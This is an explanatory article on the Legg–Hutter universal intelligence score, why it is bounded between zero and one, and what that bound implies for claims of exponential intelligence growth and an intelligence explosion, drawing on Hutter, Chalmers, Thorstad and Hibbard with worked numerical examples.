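# The bounded range of the Legg–Hutter universal intelligence score and claims of exponential intelligence growth

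## What the universal intelligence score is and why it lies between zero and one

The universal intelligence score, written Υ (capital upsilon), is a number meant to measure the general intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine. It is the agent's expected reward summed over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some seventy informal definitions of intelligence and wanted to formalize what they took to be the common idea, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

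Every agent's score lies between zero and one. Writers on the intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in machine intelligence once machines can improve themselves, speak of intelligence doubling, growing exponentially or passing the human level by orders of magnitude. It is unclear what those words mean on a scale with an upper limit. One could conclude that the limit rules out such growth, rescale the score to remove the limit, or replace the score with a measure that has none. How well these responses work depends largely on where the limit comes from, and so on how Legg and Hutter built the score.

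### Agents, environments and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. An agent, or policy, is any rule that chooses the next action from the history of actions, observations and rewards. The rule may involve chance and need not be computable; Legg and Hutter would accept a person pressing keys on a keyboard. The environment may also involve chance, but it must be computable, which means that a computer could calculate the probabilities of its observations and rewards.

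Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent gets no instructions and must learn which actions earn rewards, much as a dog learns from a trainer's treats. Almost any puzzle, game or test can be set up this way, so a large enough collection of environments can represent the "wide range" in the informal definition.

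The next step is to turn a stream of rewards into one number, the agent's value in that environment. If we just add up the rewards, the sum may be infinite, and the ranking of two agents can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly settles on a reward of 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle from then on. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

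The usual remedy is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away counts for about 0.42, and nothing beyond about twenty cycles matters much to the agent's plans. Legg and Hutter rejected discounting because any fixed horizon is too short for some task, and they wanted a single definition with no parameter to set. They instead required that the total reward an environment ever gives cannot exceed one. The value V(π, μ) of agent π in environment μ is the expected sum of rewards, so it lies between zero and one by stipulation.

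Later work went back to discounting and kept the bound. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restricts each reward to between zero and one, multiplies it by its discount, and divides the total by the sum of all the discounts. The value is then a weighted average of numbers between zero and one, so it also lies in that range. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that in an environment that never ends, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them does not change which policies are best. The number one is therefore only a choice of unit. Having some bound on rewards matters more, because sums of unbounded rewards may diverge, making it unclear which action is best.

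Legg and Hutter defend the cap on reward against the objection that the real world has no such cap. They argue that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, not a property of the universe itself. In humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and assigns rewards, and the cap would apply to that system. Legg and Hutter include this system in the environment for simplicity. On this reading, the cap limits how much reward an agent can collect for success, but not what it can do to the world.

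### The weights

There are infinitely many environments, so if they all had the same positive weight, their total weight would be infinite. The weights must therefore differ, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should therefore score well on average, and it will if simple environments carry most of the weight.

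Legg and Hutter define "simple" precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. An environment's complexity is the complexity of its number in a fixed list of all computable environments. Program lengths depend on which universal computer is chosen as the reference machine, so a different machine would give different lengths and weights.

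Each additional bit of program length halves the weight of an environment, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits weighs 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits weighs about a millionth. Putting weight and value together gives the definition:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ that satisfy the cap on reward. Each environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment with an intricate structure can still give the full reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy.

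The weights add up to at most one because Legg and Hutter chose a prefix machine as the reference machine. On a prefix machine, no valid program is the beginning of another. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the results are written as bits, the chance that the string begins with a given program of n bits is 2^(−n). The string cannot begin with two different valid programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most one, a result known as the Kraft inequality. Different environments have different shortest programs, so the inequality applies to their weights.

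Two papers criticize the appeal to simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the score as a scalar measure of performance in decision making and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining it this way. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that the score is biased toward simple environments, because performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines it, even though nearly all environments are more complex. This objection is plainly right about single environments, since one with a complexity above 100 can change the score by less than 2^(−100). Together, however, the complex environments carry more weight than that figure suggests, because their number grows almost as fast as their individual weights shrink.

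Neither criticism affects the bound. Leike and Hutter allow any positive weights whose sum is at most one, and the score stays between zero and one for all of them, including weights that don't follow Occam's razor.

### Floor, ceiling and AIXI

With values between zero and one, and weights that add up to at most one, no score can be negative or exceed one. A slightly finer argument shows that no agent can reach either end. Among the computable environments is one that pays the maximum whatever the agent does, and another that never pays anything. Leike and Hutter name them heaven and hell. Even the most inept agent collects the full reward in heaven, so its score is at least the weight of heaven, which is above zero. Even the most capable agent gets nothing in hell, so its score is at most one minus the weight of hell. Every agent therefore falls between a floor above zero and a ceiling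 below one. (Under the 2007 rule, heaven would have to stop paying once its rewards had added up to one, but the argument is the same.)

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter designed some years before the score existed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, and its initial degree of belief in each is proportional to the weight 2^(−K(μ)). It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule as observations come in. At each step it considers all the ways the interaction might continue and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI as the policy with the highest value in a mixture of all the environments, and extends the idea to goals other than a sum of rewards. Since Υ is the value of a policy in that mixture, AIXI has the highest score by construction. Legg and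 Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had built to match AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore no independent evidence of its intelligence. That evidence has to come from other theorems about what AIXI can learn, and from how well the formula captures the informal idea of intelligence.

AIXI has the highest score because no other agent can beat its weighted average reward across environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of routes to superhuman AI with Legg and Hutter among its authors, points out that AIXI still does not earn the highest possible reward in every environment. It starts out not knowing which environment it is in, and it loses reward while finding out.

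The lowest score belongs to what Leike and Hutter describe as AIXI's twin sister, an agent that minimises expected reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, because an agent that reliably avoids reward would reliably earn it if the rewards were inverted. Ordinary bad agents, such as one that acts at random, score well above the minimum.

No computer program can be AIXI, because it would have to compute K, which no program can do in general. But Leike's thesis proves that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to any number between the minimum and maximum, including the maximum itself. A program can get near the maximum by storing a table of AIXI's actions for a large enough number of initial steps, since discounting makes later steps count for very little. The table would be absurdly large, but the score ignores memory, speed and cost.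 Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out. They consider it a worthwhile research aim but argue that it doesn't belong in a definition of intelligence.

If agents may act at random, every score between the minimum and the maximum is achievable. To achieve a given score, the agent described in the thesis tosses a suitably biased coin once at the start, then always follows either AIXI, which has the maximum score, or its twin, which has the minimum.

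Legg and Hutter rank several familiar agents without giving numerical scores. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with little weight in the score. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations scores higher than both Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random. It scores higher still if it also remembers the previous cycle, since it can then discover that alternating between two actions brings reward. Planning two steps ahead raises the score further. For example, in a game where an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one, only an agent that looks past the next reward will climb.

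For more complicated agents, it is usually hard to prove which of two has the higher score. Legg and Hutter say of humans only that their score might be low compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The scale therefore has no mark for "human level", where most talk of an intelligence explosion starts. Nobody can calculate a score exactly, either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is not suited to direct use on real agents, and that a practical test has to estimate the score from a finite sample of environments.

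### An example with four environments

As a small example, suppose there were only four environments. One always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and each has a weight of 1/8. An easy task has a weight of 1/2 and a hard task 1/4. These would be the weights if the shortest programs were 0 for the easy task, 10 for the hard task, and 110 and 111 for the other two. No program is the beginning of another, and the weights add up to exactly one. The table shows the value that each of five agents earns in each environment and the resulting score.

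| Agent | Always pays 1 (weight 1/8) | Always pays 0 (weight 1/8) | Easy task (weight 1/2) | Hard task (weight 1/4) | Score Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Random | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.825 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

The learner's score, for instance, is 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.60. The floor is 0.125 and the ceiling is 0.875. The random agent is 0.475 below the ceiling, the learner 0.275 and the strong agent 0.05.

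This toy example simplifies the real score. The real sum has infinitely many terms and can't be computed, and a real reference machine would be unlikely to give an interesting task a shorter program than an environment that does nothing. The best agent here is also perfect at both tasks, whereas AIXI loses some reward while it learns. Still, the example has the features that matter for growth: the lowest possible score is above zero, the highest is below one, and agents that do well at most tasks have scores close together near the maximum. It also shows how different two agents with similar scores can be. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start and then acts as either the best or the worst possible agent scores 0.5, midway between the random agent and the learner, but behaves like neither.

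### Kinds of growth and kinds of scale

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional change per unit of time. A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, so it always takes the same time to double. At a continuous rate of 10% a year, it doubles about every 6.9 years. Genewein and colleagues give effective compute as a current example, meaning the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms. They estimate yearly gains of about 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, which multiply to 11.25, and they round this down to tenfold a year.

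In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. If a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, and its growth rate is always proportional to its size, it reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 and 8 after 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula gives infinity at year 10. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The singularity hypothesis, which claims that AI will bring about an explosion of intelligence, is named after it. Genewein and colleagues consider hyperbolic growth possible if AI systems speed up AI research. They leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute brings linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

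The distinction is clear enough for compute, because one can count operations. For capabilities, it assumes a scale on which proportions are meaningful, and many scales lack this property. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by what their numbers can support, and temperature illustrates the types that matter here. Sorting days into cold, mild and hot gives an ordinal scale, on which only order is meaningful. Any monotone rescaling, which changes the numbers but keeps their order, is as good as the original. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences are also meaningful. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios of Celsius temperatures are not meaningful, because the zero is arbitrary. The kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible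 temperature, so it is a ratio scale, and 200 K is twice 100 K.

Whether the word "exponential" applies at all depends on the type of scale. Suppose a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C in one hour and to 40 °C in the next. In Celsius the temperature doubles each hour, which looks exponential. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104, so the temperature is multiplied by 1.36 in the first hour and 1.53 in the second, and the growth rate seems to be rising. In kelvins the factors are about 1.04 and 1.07. All three scales describe the same warming, but only the Kelvin scale has a zero that gives the growth rate a physical meaning.

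No agent can score zero on Υ, although the scale starts at zero and so looks like a ratio scale. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure instead of an IQ, which only compares a person with a population, partly because the performance of some machines might be "many orders of magnitude greater" than that of others. It is hard to see how the score they went on to define could show such a difference. In the toy example, the best agent scores seven times as much as the worst and about 2.2 times as much as an agent that acts at random. The random agent's score of 0.40 can double only once, to 0.80, and the learner's 0.60 cannot double at all, because no agent can score 1.2. It is therefore unclear what doubling would mean in a prediction that the learner's successors will double in intelligence every year.

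## The argument that a ceiling rules out sustained exponential growth

The learner that cannot double its score is one case of a general argument. If Υ measures intelligence, and no agent can score above the ceiling, then intelligence cannot keep growing exponentially. The mathematics is not in dispute. Whether it rules out the growth people have predicted depends on how large that growth is and how far below the ceiling humans score.

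### The growth claim

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) rejects the prediction but states it carefully, in three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of self-improving machines), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965: a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, which could do the same.

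Thorstad notes that "accelerating" can mean two things. "Growth rate" usually means proportional change, but some people use it for absolute change, so that going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both.

Exponential growth is often too slow for what people have in mind. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes about 20. Most authors have therefore assumed faster growth. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

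The growth also has to last. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum target at two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers asks for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad therefore examines the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed humans by orders of magnitude.

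Thorstad's own objections are mostly empirical. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that hardware runs into physical limits. He says these are reasons to doubt the hypothesis but do not make it physically impossible. An argument from the ceiling would be stronger if it worked, because it would hold however easy the research was.

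### Worlds with a best player

Hutter himself raises this objection in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He points out that the theory has a most intelligent agent, AIXI, and that "at face value" this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

He illustrates the point with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games, where the goal is to win or at least not lose. A program can easily learn an optimal strategy by playing against itself, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Once the players have learned such a strategy, their intelligence stops growing, however fast their computers become.

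Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. Unlike in tic-tac-toe, this search is far too long to carry out in practice. (Hutter thinks the universe might hold enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.) Players in a chess world can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world may be like this, with machines approaching AIXI's score but never reaching it. The total rise in the score is limited, and the rise in real intelligence may be limited too.

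The examples also separate intelligence from speed, which many arguments for an explosion treat as the same thing. If an agent and its world both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and may choose better actions, but it cannot do better than the best policy. Υ does not measure speed, because the environment waits for each action. Computing speed could therefore grow exponentially for decades while the score hardly changed. In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson read Hutter as unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to just thinking faster.

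Hutter distinguishes two events that are often both called a "singularity". An intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. The ceiling rules out a singularity in Υ, and Bostrom's curve with it, because no score is infinite. It does not rule out an explosion if humans are far enough below the ceiling. Hutter had already said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that the upper bound might fall short of the intelligence that a singularity would involve (reported in The New Atlantis, 2009).

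### How many doublings are left

An agent's score s can grow by a factor of at most ceiling/s, so the agent has at most log₂(ceiling/s) doublings left. The ceiling is below one, so an agent that scores 0.01 has fewer than log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings left. The random agent in the toy example has about 1.1 left.

The ceiling also limits how long a growth rate can be sustained. The growth rate added up over any period equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final score to the starting score, s, so the total can never exceed ln(ceiling/s). For a starting score of 0.01, the total is less than 4.61, so growth at a continuous rate of 10% a year could last at most 46 years, and growth at 1% at most 461. The growth rate therefore cannot stay above any positive constant forever. The table gives the limits for the toy agents and for some lower scores.

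| Starting score | Ceiling | Doublings left | Longest possible growth at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.825 (strong agent) | 0.875 | 0.08 | 7 months |
| 0.60 (learner) | 0.875 | 0.54 | 3.8 years |
| 0.40 (random agent) | 0.875 | 1.1 | 7.8 years |
| 0.01 | below 1 | under 6.7 | under 47 years |
| 0.001 | below 1 | under 10 | under 70 years |
| 0.000001 | below 1 | under 20 | under 139 years |

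A very low starting score adds little room for exponential growth. An agent that starts a thousand times lower has room for only about ten more doublings, which take about 69 years at 10% growth a year.

The score can still rise forever if the growth rate falls fast enough. Yearly rates that start at 10% and halve each year add up to 20% and would be possible for the learner. Rates of 10% divided by n in year n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) also fall toward zero, but their sum has no limit. That growth would eventually carry any agent past the ceiling, so it is impossible too.

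The ceiling rules out sustained growth by a fixed amount as well as by a fixed proportion. The score can rise by at most the gap to the ceiling, so a steady gain of 0.01 a year must end within a century.

This is a problem for a scenario in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, which builds on an argument about speed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose machines do the research, and computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the machines experience time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. Chalmers adds the assumption that each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, so that both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years. He grants that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere. If intelligence means Υ, the ceiling stops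 the growth in intelligence even without physical limits, though later machines might still get faster. From a score of 0.01, at most 48 generations can each improve by 10%, and from the learner's 0.60 only three can.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a related objection to Chalmers, that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. In a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because they require each generation to exceed the one before by at least a fixed positive amount δ. This answers McDermott's formal point but makes the argument more vulnerable to a ceiling. With steps of at least 0.05, the toy learner can have no more than five successors, because the gap to the ceiling is 0.275. At some point, then, the premise that every generation can build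 one better by at least δ must be false. Chalmers can avoid this only if his measure of intelligence has no ceiling, which rules out Υ. His original paper assumes only that some measure assigns a value to every system.

The ceiling limits the size of the predicted growth as well as its duration. For machines to exceed humans a thousandfold, the human score must be below a thousandth of the ceiling. This is impossible in the toy example, where even the worst possible agent scores a seventh of the ceiling. The real score includes heaven, an environment that always gives every agent the full reward. If heaven's shortest program had nine bits or fewer, heaven's weight would be at least 1/512, and every agent would score more than a thousandth of the ceiling.

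Whether the prediction in the mouse comparison is possible can depend on whether "as far above" refers to a difference or a ratio. Suppose that a mouse scored 0.40 on the toy scale and the most intelligent human 0.60. A machine as far above that human as the human is above the mouse would score 0.80 if the phrase refers to the difference. It would score 0.90 if the phrase refers to the ratio, and no agent can score 0.90. Whether ratios of the score mean anything is a separate question.

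Thorstad points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he asks which notion of intelligence could make that true. Υ could increase by that factor, about 25 doublings, only if the computers of 1972 scored less than about one 33-millionth of the ceiling.

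### Growth that looks exponential at first

A limit on the total number of doublings does not determine how quickly the first ones come. Many quantities with a ceiling follow an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the percentage growth rate is a constant multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still left. The rate is 99% of that constant when the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, 50% when it is halfway up, and 10% when it is at 90%.

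The table compares such a curve with true exponential growth. Both start at 0.1% of the ceiling, and the exponential curve doubles every year.

| Year | Exponential growth (% of ceiling) | S-shaped growth (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 50.6 |
| 12 | 409.6 | 80.4 |
| 15 | 3,277 | 97.0 |

For the first five years, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart, and anyone whose measurements were slightly noisy would report steady doubling. After ten years, the exponential curve has passed the ceiling, while the S-shaped curve is halfway to it.

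Thorstad gives world population as a real example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and economic models describe its growth in that period as exponential or even hyperbolic. A well-known 1960 paper calculated that if hyperbolic growth continued, the population would be infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and in the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

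He uses the case to warn against extrapolating fast growth, but it also weakens the ceiling argument, which needs a premise about how close humans are to the ceiling. If humans were at 0.1% of the ceiling and machines followed the S-shaped curve from there, the machines would score about 500 times as much as humans within ten years. That would be an explosion in Hutter's sense and would pass the lower of Loosemore and Goertzel's two targets, even though the growth would not last. If humans were at 20% of the ceiling, no machine could score more than five times as much as they do.

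### Where humans stand on the scale

Hutter asks whether humans score so far below the ceiling that an observer would still, in effect, see an explosion. The alternative is that humans are already close to the ceiling. Machines with enormous computing power would then be more intelligent than humans, but not incomprehensibly so. Humans could record a fast machine society and follow it by playing the recording in slow motion.

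He doubts that humans are near the top but cannot rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. He sees no good reason why this series should end with humans. Chalmers similarly argues that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution, an unplanned process, had come close to its limits.

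These arguments make it likely that minds much more capable than human ones are possible, but we can infer less from them about Υ. Hutter admits that we cannot pinpoint what makes humans more intelligent than dogs, and suggests technology, large-scale changes to the environment, consciousness and dominance over other species as candidates. None of these has an obvious place in the short programs that carry the most weight in the score.

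A human is very unlikely to score below a thousandth of the ceiling. The ceiling is AIXI's score, so the human would have to earn, on weighted average, less than a thousandth of the reward that AIXI earns. An agent receives some of that reward whatever it does, and much of the rest comes from simple environments. A person who played the coin game or the slide game would probably find the best strategy within a few dozen rounds. Unless the weights were very unusual, they would get far more than a thousandth of the available reward. Even if humans score lower than some learning algorithms, as Legg and Hutter thought possible, that would not imply a score low enough to leave room for a thousandfold increase.

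Hutter's reason for taking the opposite possibility seriously is weaker. He notes that behaviour thought irrational has often turned out to be rational once the person's goal is known, so humans might already achieve their goals almost perfectly. But Υ measures how well an agent achieves the goal its environment sets through rewards, not goals of its own. A person who ignored the rewards to pursue something else would get a lower score, however rational the choice.

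If humans do score fairly high, the machines people worry about may differ from humans mainly in ways the score doesn't measure. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. He considers it many levels beyond humans, even if human algorithms are already close to the best possible. Its Υ might be only slightly above a human's, because finishing sooner doesn't raise the score when the environment waits for the agent to act.

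### Small leads with large effects

Hutter's other reply is that the differences near the ceiling are small but still important. He suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which agents survive, hold power or transform the universe. He compares this to winner-takes-all sports decided by a split second, but concedes that the analogy is weak.

A simple calculation supports it better. Suppose one player wins 51% of games against another, with no draws and each game independent of the others. The advantage is barely noticeable in a single game, but the better player has about a 74% chance of winning the majority in a match of 1,001 games, and about a 98% chance in a match of 10,000. If the prize depends on the match result, a lead of two percentage points per game makes winning the prize nearly certain when the match is long enough.

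Υ already accounts for this effect. In an environment that rewards each game won, an agent that improves from winning 50% of games to winning 51% raises its value by 0.01. In an environment that rewards only winning a match of 10,001 games, the same improvement raises its value from 0.50 to about 0.98. Υ includes both environments in its sum. Because the score already includes any effect that a computable environment rewards, that effect can't be counted again as a separate reason to think the more successful agent is more intelligent than its score suggests.

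The improvement can have almost no effect on the score if the environment has a small weight. If the long match had the weight of the toy example's hard task, 1/4, the improvement would add 0.12 to the score. If its shortest program were 100 bits long, the improvement would add about 4 × 10⁻³¹. An environment that contains a society of near-optimal agents would presumably need a much longer program. Υ could therefore stay the same to thirty decimal places even if an agent went from an even chance of beating its rivals to near certainty.

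The cap on reward can also hide large effects. An environment might reward an agent for each star it controls, but the total reward cannot exceed one. If the first star brings half the full reward, the second brings half of the remainder, and so on, an agent with ten stars receives 0.999 and an agent with ten thousand receives almost exactly one. The second agent controls a thousand times as many stars, but its value is only about 0.1% higher.

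So Hutter is right that a small lead in Υ can matter enormously, but the lead is still small and the score still does not grow exponentially. Wealth, territory or some other effect of intelligence might grow exponentially. Anyone forecasting such growth has to specify the effect and give evidence that it will keep growing. The chance of winning cannot be that effect, because it also has a ceiling, at 100%.

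One could instead ignore how much more reward one agent earns than another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares two agents only by which earns more in each environment, so a lead of 10,000 units of reward counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. This suits winner-take-all settings, but it only ranks agents, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a ranking alone.

### Gains that the weights hide

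The long match is an extreme case of a general feature of the score. Going from total failure to mastery of one 100-bit environment adds at most 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, to an agent's score. If that environment represented the design of better computer chips, mastering it could be the most important advance in a civilisation's history and still might not change the first thirty decimal places of the score.

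Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, explains why some version of this is unavoidable. If there are infinitely many environments and their total weight is finite, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. A finite number of environments therefore determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score. In the shorter version of the paper, published in 2009, Hibbard concludes that a less intelligent agent that makes some lucky early choices in simple environments can gain a lead that a more intelligent agent cannot make up by good choices in very difficult ones.

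This result holds for any way of dividing a finite total weight among infinitely many environments, so it does not determine how many environments matter. The number could be astronomically large, since there could be up to 2^100 environments with a complexity of exactly 100 bits. If an agent gained a skill that took it from failure to full success in 2^90 of them, its score would rise by 2^(−10), or about a thousandth. Mastering one complex task therefore raises the score much less than gaining a general skill that helps with a great many.

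Hibbard gives a reason to expect less even from general skills. Complex environments take longer to learn. If every environment gives most of its weight to the same early period, even the best agents will have learned too little by the end of it to get any reward in the most complex ones. This is too strong a claim about all complex environments, since some give high reward whatever the agent does. But where success depends on learning, the argument implies that agents at any level of intelligence can gain little reward.

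Hibbard also questions giving shorter programs more weight. Occam's razor favours short programs when the programs are answers, such as an agent's explanations of what it has observed, but in the definition of Υ they are questions put to the agent. He argues that longer programs pose harder questions, so they should arguably count for more.

To make that possible, he proposes a score based on finite-state machines, which are environments with a fixed number of internal states, and sets an upper limit on that number. The score then covers only finitely many environments, so the weights no longer have to shrink, and complex environments can have more weight than simple ones. But he also proves that if no environment can ever return to an earlier state, and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, then every agent gets exactly the same score, however intelligent it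 is. An agent in such a collection cannot use the past to predict the future.

Even with well-chosen weights, Hibbard's finite score is an average of values between zero and one, so it has a ceiling and the same limit on doublings applies. The weights can, however, change the score at which humans start. If 99.95% of the weight were on tasks at which humans earned nothing and a perfect agent earned everything, humans would score at most 0.0005, and a machine could score about 2,000 times as high. That is about eleven doublings, enough for the growth that Loosemore and Goertzel describe. If most of the weight were on tasks that humans already do well, the same machine might not achieve even one doubling.

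## Rescaling the score so that it can grow without limit

Hibbard's weights would change how many times a score could double before reaching its upper bound, but the number would still be finite. A monotone rescaling could remove the bound, because it only has to keep the agents in the same order. As an agent's original score slowly approached the best possible one, its rescaled score could grow exponentially or even go to infinity.

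### Hutter's chess example

In a simple example from his chess world, Hutter sets the intelligence of a perfect player at I = 1 and supposes that the best available program at any time t before 1 has intelligence I = t. The best program has half the intelligence of a perfect player at time 0.5 and 90% at time 0.9. Progress is steady, without an explosion, and ends with perfect play at time 1.

Hutter then measures intelligence by 1/(1−I) instead. This ranks all imperfect players in the same order, since a smaller gap to perfection gives a larger number. The best program now scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, although the programs and the games they play are the same as before.

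Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but thinks it probably involves no real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 there makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent. In his tic-tac-toe world, a program can easily learn to play perfectly, which raises I to 1 and makes 1/(1−I) infinite. Reaching infinity on this scale is therefore not a sign of anything remarkable.

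The rescaled score can still have a concrete meaning. Suppose I is the chance that a program finds the best move in a position, and each position is independent of the others. Then 1/(1−I) is the average number of positions up to and including its first mistake. This is 10 for a program that errs once in ten positions and 1,000 for one that errs once in a thousand. The second program is a hundred times as reliable, though not necessarily a hundred times as intelligent.

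### One path on four scales

Hutter's program becomes perfect in a finite time. The effect of the scale is even clearer with a program that only approaches perfection. Suppose its gap to perfection halves every year, so that its score after t years is I = 1 − 2^(−t).

| Year | Raw score I | 1/(1−I) | −log₂(1−I) | Odds I/(1−I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
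| 3 | 0.875 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 32 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |

The raw score levels off, gaining 0.5 in the first year and less than 0.001 in the tenth. On the scale 1/(1−I), the program's score doubles every year. The logarithm is the number of times the gap has halved, so it rises linearly, by one a year. The odds triple between years 1 and 2, then grow by factors of 2.33 and 2.14, and soon roughly double every year. Only 1/(1−I) is Hutter's, and the other two are illustrations. Both are standard ways to stretch a scale that runs from zero to one, and researchers use the logarithm of the odds when they fit logistic curves to AI test scores.

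The programs in the table fit McDermott's description on one scale and Chalmers's on the other, so the choice of scale also matters to their dispute. The raw score rises by McDermott's shrinking steps of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. On the logarithmic scale, each year's program makes the fixed minimum gain δ that Chalmers required in reply, with δ = 1.

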